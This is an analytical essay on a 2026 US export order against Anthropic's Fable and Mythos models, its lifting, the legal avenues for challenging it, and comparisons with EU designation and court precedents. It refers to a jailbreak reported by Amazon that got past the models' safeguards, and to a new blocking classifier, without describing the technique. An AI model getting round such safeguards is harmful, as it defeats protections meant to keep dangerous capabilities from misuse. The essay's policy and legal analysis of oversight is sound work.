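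The company has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score jailbreaks on four points: how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily someone can find the technique. With such a score, the two sides would have had specific ratings to dispute. The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first point if Anthropic's comparison is right, but it could still score high on the others.

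The dispute was thus mainly about safeguards. The US government acted because it believed the safeguards had failed, and relented after Anthropic improved them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, safeguards do not remove a model's systemic-risk status.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a letter allowing a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress". Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, but only for customers the government had approved.

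Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Neither side had to concede anything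 about the original evidence. If Commerce restricts another model because of a similar jailbreak, its developer will have no ruling or published finding to rely on.

The control on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was even less formal. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the first release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. The restrictions included government approval of each customer and a limit of about 20 partners, and were more severe than OpenAI had expected, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI announced the limited preview on 26 June and objected to making such a process the long-term default. Stan's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026) reports that the model became public on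 9 July after a government review.

OpenAI had nothing to appeal, because it had agreed to a request. It could lawfully have refused, but according to Sacks, Anthropic had refused a similar request two weeks earlier and then received the export order. To challenge an informal request in court, a company would probably have to prove that officials had threatened it.

### Whether Commerce had the power

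Commerce has often used "is informed" letters, which tell one company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. It has mostly sent them to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a Commerce regulation that allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries. The second ground fits the order badly, because it concerns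 particular countries and the order covered foreigners from every country.

A more basic objection is that a customer who sends a prompt to a model on Anthropic's servers receives an answer, not the model. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not cover it.

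Commerce could respond that rivals can use a model's outputs to train their own, so access gives away part of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program is not an export, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and considered the legal authority plausible. Some outputs might be controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone build hacking tools. But that theory would justify controls on particular outputs more easily than a ban on all foreign use.

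### What Anthropic could have done

Ignoring the letter would have been reckless, because wilful violations of the Act can lead to up to 20 years in prison. The company had four lawful ways to respond.

| Route | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The company offers evidence and improvements | The government decides what is enough |
| Licence application | Officials must normally decide within 90 days or refer the case to the President; before refusing, they give reasons and 20 days to reply | Slow, and the company has to persuade them |
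| Appeal within Commerce | The company writes to the Under Secretary in charge of export controls within 45 days | The order stays in force unless the Under Secretary suspends it |
| Lawsuit | A federal court can block or cancel the order | The export statute excludes most of the usual grounds |

An appeal would have been especially awkward in June because the Commerce Secretary had signed the letter. The company would have been asking the Under Secretary to overrule a superior.

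Negotiation was the sensible choice because it restored access within 18 days. It also gave the government leverage, since the models stayed offline while the parties talked. Anthropic made commitments about future models that a court could hardly have imposed.

Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech, a US legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued instead, asking a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform on the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). A customer in this position could hardly ever challenge a designation in the EU, while in the United States it normally has to show that the government's action caused it concrete harm that a court can remedy.

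The government withdrew the order a week later, which gave it a reason to ask the court to dismiss the case as moot. But in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), which concerned a man the government had removed from its No Fly List, the Supreme Court held that stopping the challenged conduct does not make a case moot unless the government shows that it cannot reasonably be expected to resume it. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, which would make that harder to show.

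### What the export statute leaves to the courts

Federal courts normally review agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge can cancel a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important matter, contradicted its own evidence or failed to explain itself. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from this review. Anthropic therefore could not have won merely by proving that Commerce had misread the Amazon report. In the EU, a provider would raise that sort of error in the General Court.

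A company can still claim that Commerce exceeded its powers. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), under an earlier export law, the federal appeals court in Washington set aside a penalty because the official who imposed it had exceeded the powers Congress granted, even though the law called the decision final. Such claims are hard to win, however. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the same court ruled against a Chinese textile company that sought an injunction after Commerce put it on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour, because the company could not point to a clear violation of the statute. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared claims of this kind to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

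The argument that access is not an export is therefore weaker in court than it first appears. In an ordinary case, the judge would decide what "export" means, but under this test Commerce could win with a debatable reading. A procedural argument might do better. The statute ties controls on emerging technologies to a process in which several agencies identify the technology and the public can comment. Four members of Congress from both parties asked in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had followed this process. Commerce could reply that the statute mentions informing a single person as a form of interim control, but that does not explain how Commerce can skip identifying the technology first.

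Constitutional claims also survive, because courts do not assume that Congress meant to exclude them:

- **Due process.** In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a US Navy site. The appeals court in Washington held that the company should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it, although the statute barred review of the President's decision itself. A model developer could ask for the same. The government would argue that nobody has a right to export and that an emergency justifies hearing the company afterwards.
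- **Free speech.** A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, that the First Amendment protects source code. It is much less settled whether it protects a model's answers. Legion also argued that Fable 5 falls under an exemption for informational materials, but that exemption belongs to the emergency-powers law behind most US sanctions, not to the export statute.
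- **Retaliation.** The government may not use a lawful power to punish a company for its opinions.

For a company in Anthropic's position, the due-process claim is probably the most useful because it could force the government to disclose what it tested and how, though it would not prove that the model is safe.

### MetLife and an agency's own method

Judges can examine a designation closely where ordinary review is available. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let a group of regulators called the Financial Stability Oversight Council designate companies whose collapse could threaten the economy. In December 2014, the council designated the insurer MetLife after more than a year of exchanges with the company. The designation put MetLife under Federal Reserve supervision.

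A federal judge cancelled the designation in March 2016, in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. The council's published guidance treated some factors, such as high debt, as signs of a company's vulnerability to financial distress. In MetLife's case, the council assumed the distress and examined only its consequences, while denying that it had changed its approach. The judge held that an agency may change its method but must acknowledge and explain the change. The council had also projected losses to other firms without properly estimating them, and had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The law required it to consider any other appropriate risk-related factors, and the judge thought these included the cost.

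The council appealed, but the parties agreed to end the appeal in January 2018, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. The council's 2019 guidance required it to assess the likelihood of distress and the costs and benefits of designation, but its 2023 guidance removed both requirements.

Suppose Congress set up an AI regulator subject to ordinary review, and the regulator promised in published guidance to compare models under equal conditions. If it then designated the model in the invented dispute by comparing that model's 77% with tools to a rival's 80% without them, the provider could win just by pointing to the guidance. The argument about cost would depend more on the wording of the new law. Under the June executive order, a company could hardly argue that the NSA had departed from its own method, because the method is classified and outsiders cannot tell whether the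 agency has followed it.

### Xiaomi and thin evidence

Judges are more cautious in national security cases, but they still expect evidence. In January 2021, the Department of Defense listed Xiaomi, a Chinese smartphone maker, as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from buying its shares. The law required some link to the Chinese military or its industrial base. The department relied mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and on an award the Chinese government had given its founder for contributions to the economy.

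On 12 March, in *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense*, a federal judge blocked the listing while the case continued. The judge noted that many consumer electronics companies invest in 5G and AI, and that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the same award. The department had also misquoted the legal definition it was applying. The judge doubted that serious security interests were at stake, partly because the government had hardly used the power in almost 20 years. In May, the department agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list, so no appeals court ruled on the case.

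Anthropic's comparison with weaker models uses the same logic. A fact is weak evidence for restricting one company if it is equally true of many companies the government leaves alone. The House members asked Commerce whether other publicly available models had the capability in question and whether the department had tested all of them against the same standard. Under ordinary review, a poor answer could have been enough to overturn the order.

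In 2025, however, another judge of the court that decided *Xiaomi* upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI under a successor law, so *Xiaomi* does not mean that security designations usually fail. The judge rejected several of the department's reasons but found the remaining ones sufficient. And both companies sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which a company facing an export order cannot use.

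### The supply-chain dispute

In February 2026, months before the export order, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that keeps a company's products out of military contracts. It did so because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, not because of what the models could do in a test.

A federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction against the sanctions, after the digital-rights group EFF filed a brief in support of an injunction. The judge found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public position. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different procurement law while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the military's control over its suppliers during a conflict than to one company's financial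 losses. Neither decision was final, and Anthropic was still fighting the blacklisting when the export order arrived.

These rulings show how much an early court decision can depend on the claim and on how the judge weighs the harm. A retaliation claim might also have been available against the export order. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on models with comparable cyber capabilities. Both points would help show hostility, but the government could answer that a credible partner had reported a jailbreak in Fable 5 and that it would have acted against any company. A court would then still have to examine the technical evidence.

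### Comparison with the EU

| | EU designation on the Annex XIII criteria | US export order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The provider can comment before the decision | Immediate effect, after disputed informal contacts |
| Burden | The Commission must establish the grounds | Commerce asserts a risk; the company must then obtain a licence or prove a clear legal violation |
| Evidence | Reasons and access to the file, with limits | Initially verbal, with no public technical finding |
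| Speed | Slow to impose; 10 to 33 months in comparable court cases | Hours to impose; 18 days to resolve |
| Remedy | Annulment, or reassessment after six months | Negotiated withdrawal, which Commerce can reverse |

An EU designation adds duties but leaves the model on the market, whereas the American order took two models away from every customer. The American order also came with far fewer safeguards, though one would expect the harsher measure to have better ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the Commission can also order urgent interim measures, but EU courts could review its reasoning.

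If the order was a mistake, the American process also corrected it in 18 days, while a European provider could spend two years winning in court. However, that speed depended on Anthropic's size and on pressure from its customers. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and Lutnick spoke regularly with the company. A start-up could not count on the same attention.

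### The case for flexible powers

A government that learns of a dangerous jailbreak cannot wait ten working days for comments while attackers use it. It may also be unable to publish its evidence, because a detailed description of the jailbreak would teach people how to repeat it. Christakis allows in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern, as did five senators in a letter of 3 August that criticised the process (U.S. Senate, 2026). Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models.

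Suppose keeping a model offline costs $10 million a day, and a newly reported jailbreak has a 2% chance of enabling attacks that would do $2 billion of damage. A three-day suspension costs $30 million and avoids an expected loss of $40 million, so it is worthwhile even though the jailbreak is probably harmless. If tests during those three days reduce the probability to 0.1%, the expected loss falls to $2 million, which is less than the cost of one more day offline. These numbers are invented, but they show why a government can need very little evidence to suspend a model and much more to extend the suspension.

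The June order is hardest to defend on this second point. Urgency can explain why a letter sent on a Friday evening lacked details, but not why the order had no expiry date or why Congress was still asking for the technical evaluations six days later. Secrecy is also a limited excuse, because Anthropic could have studied the jailbreak confidentially and judges can read classified evidence in private. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom Anthropic might have needed to fix the problem.

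An article in War on the Rocks proposes that Congress set up a review agency. The government would bear the burden of proof, no restriction could continue without a written decision and an independently validated finding, and orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. The government could still act within hours, but a mistaken order would be easier to end. However, if an evaluation ran late, the automatic lapse could put a dangerous model back online. Allowing a single short extension, with the reasons given to the company, would reduce that danger without letting an emergency order continue indefinitely.
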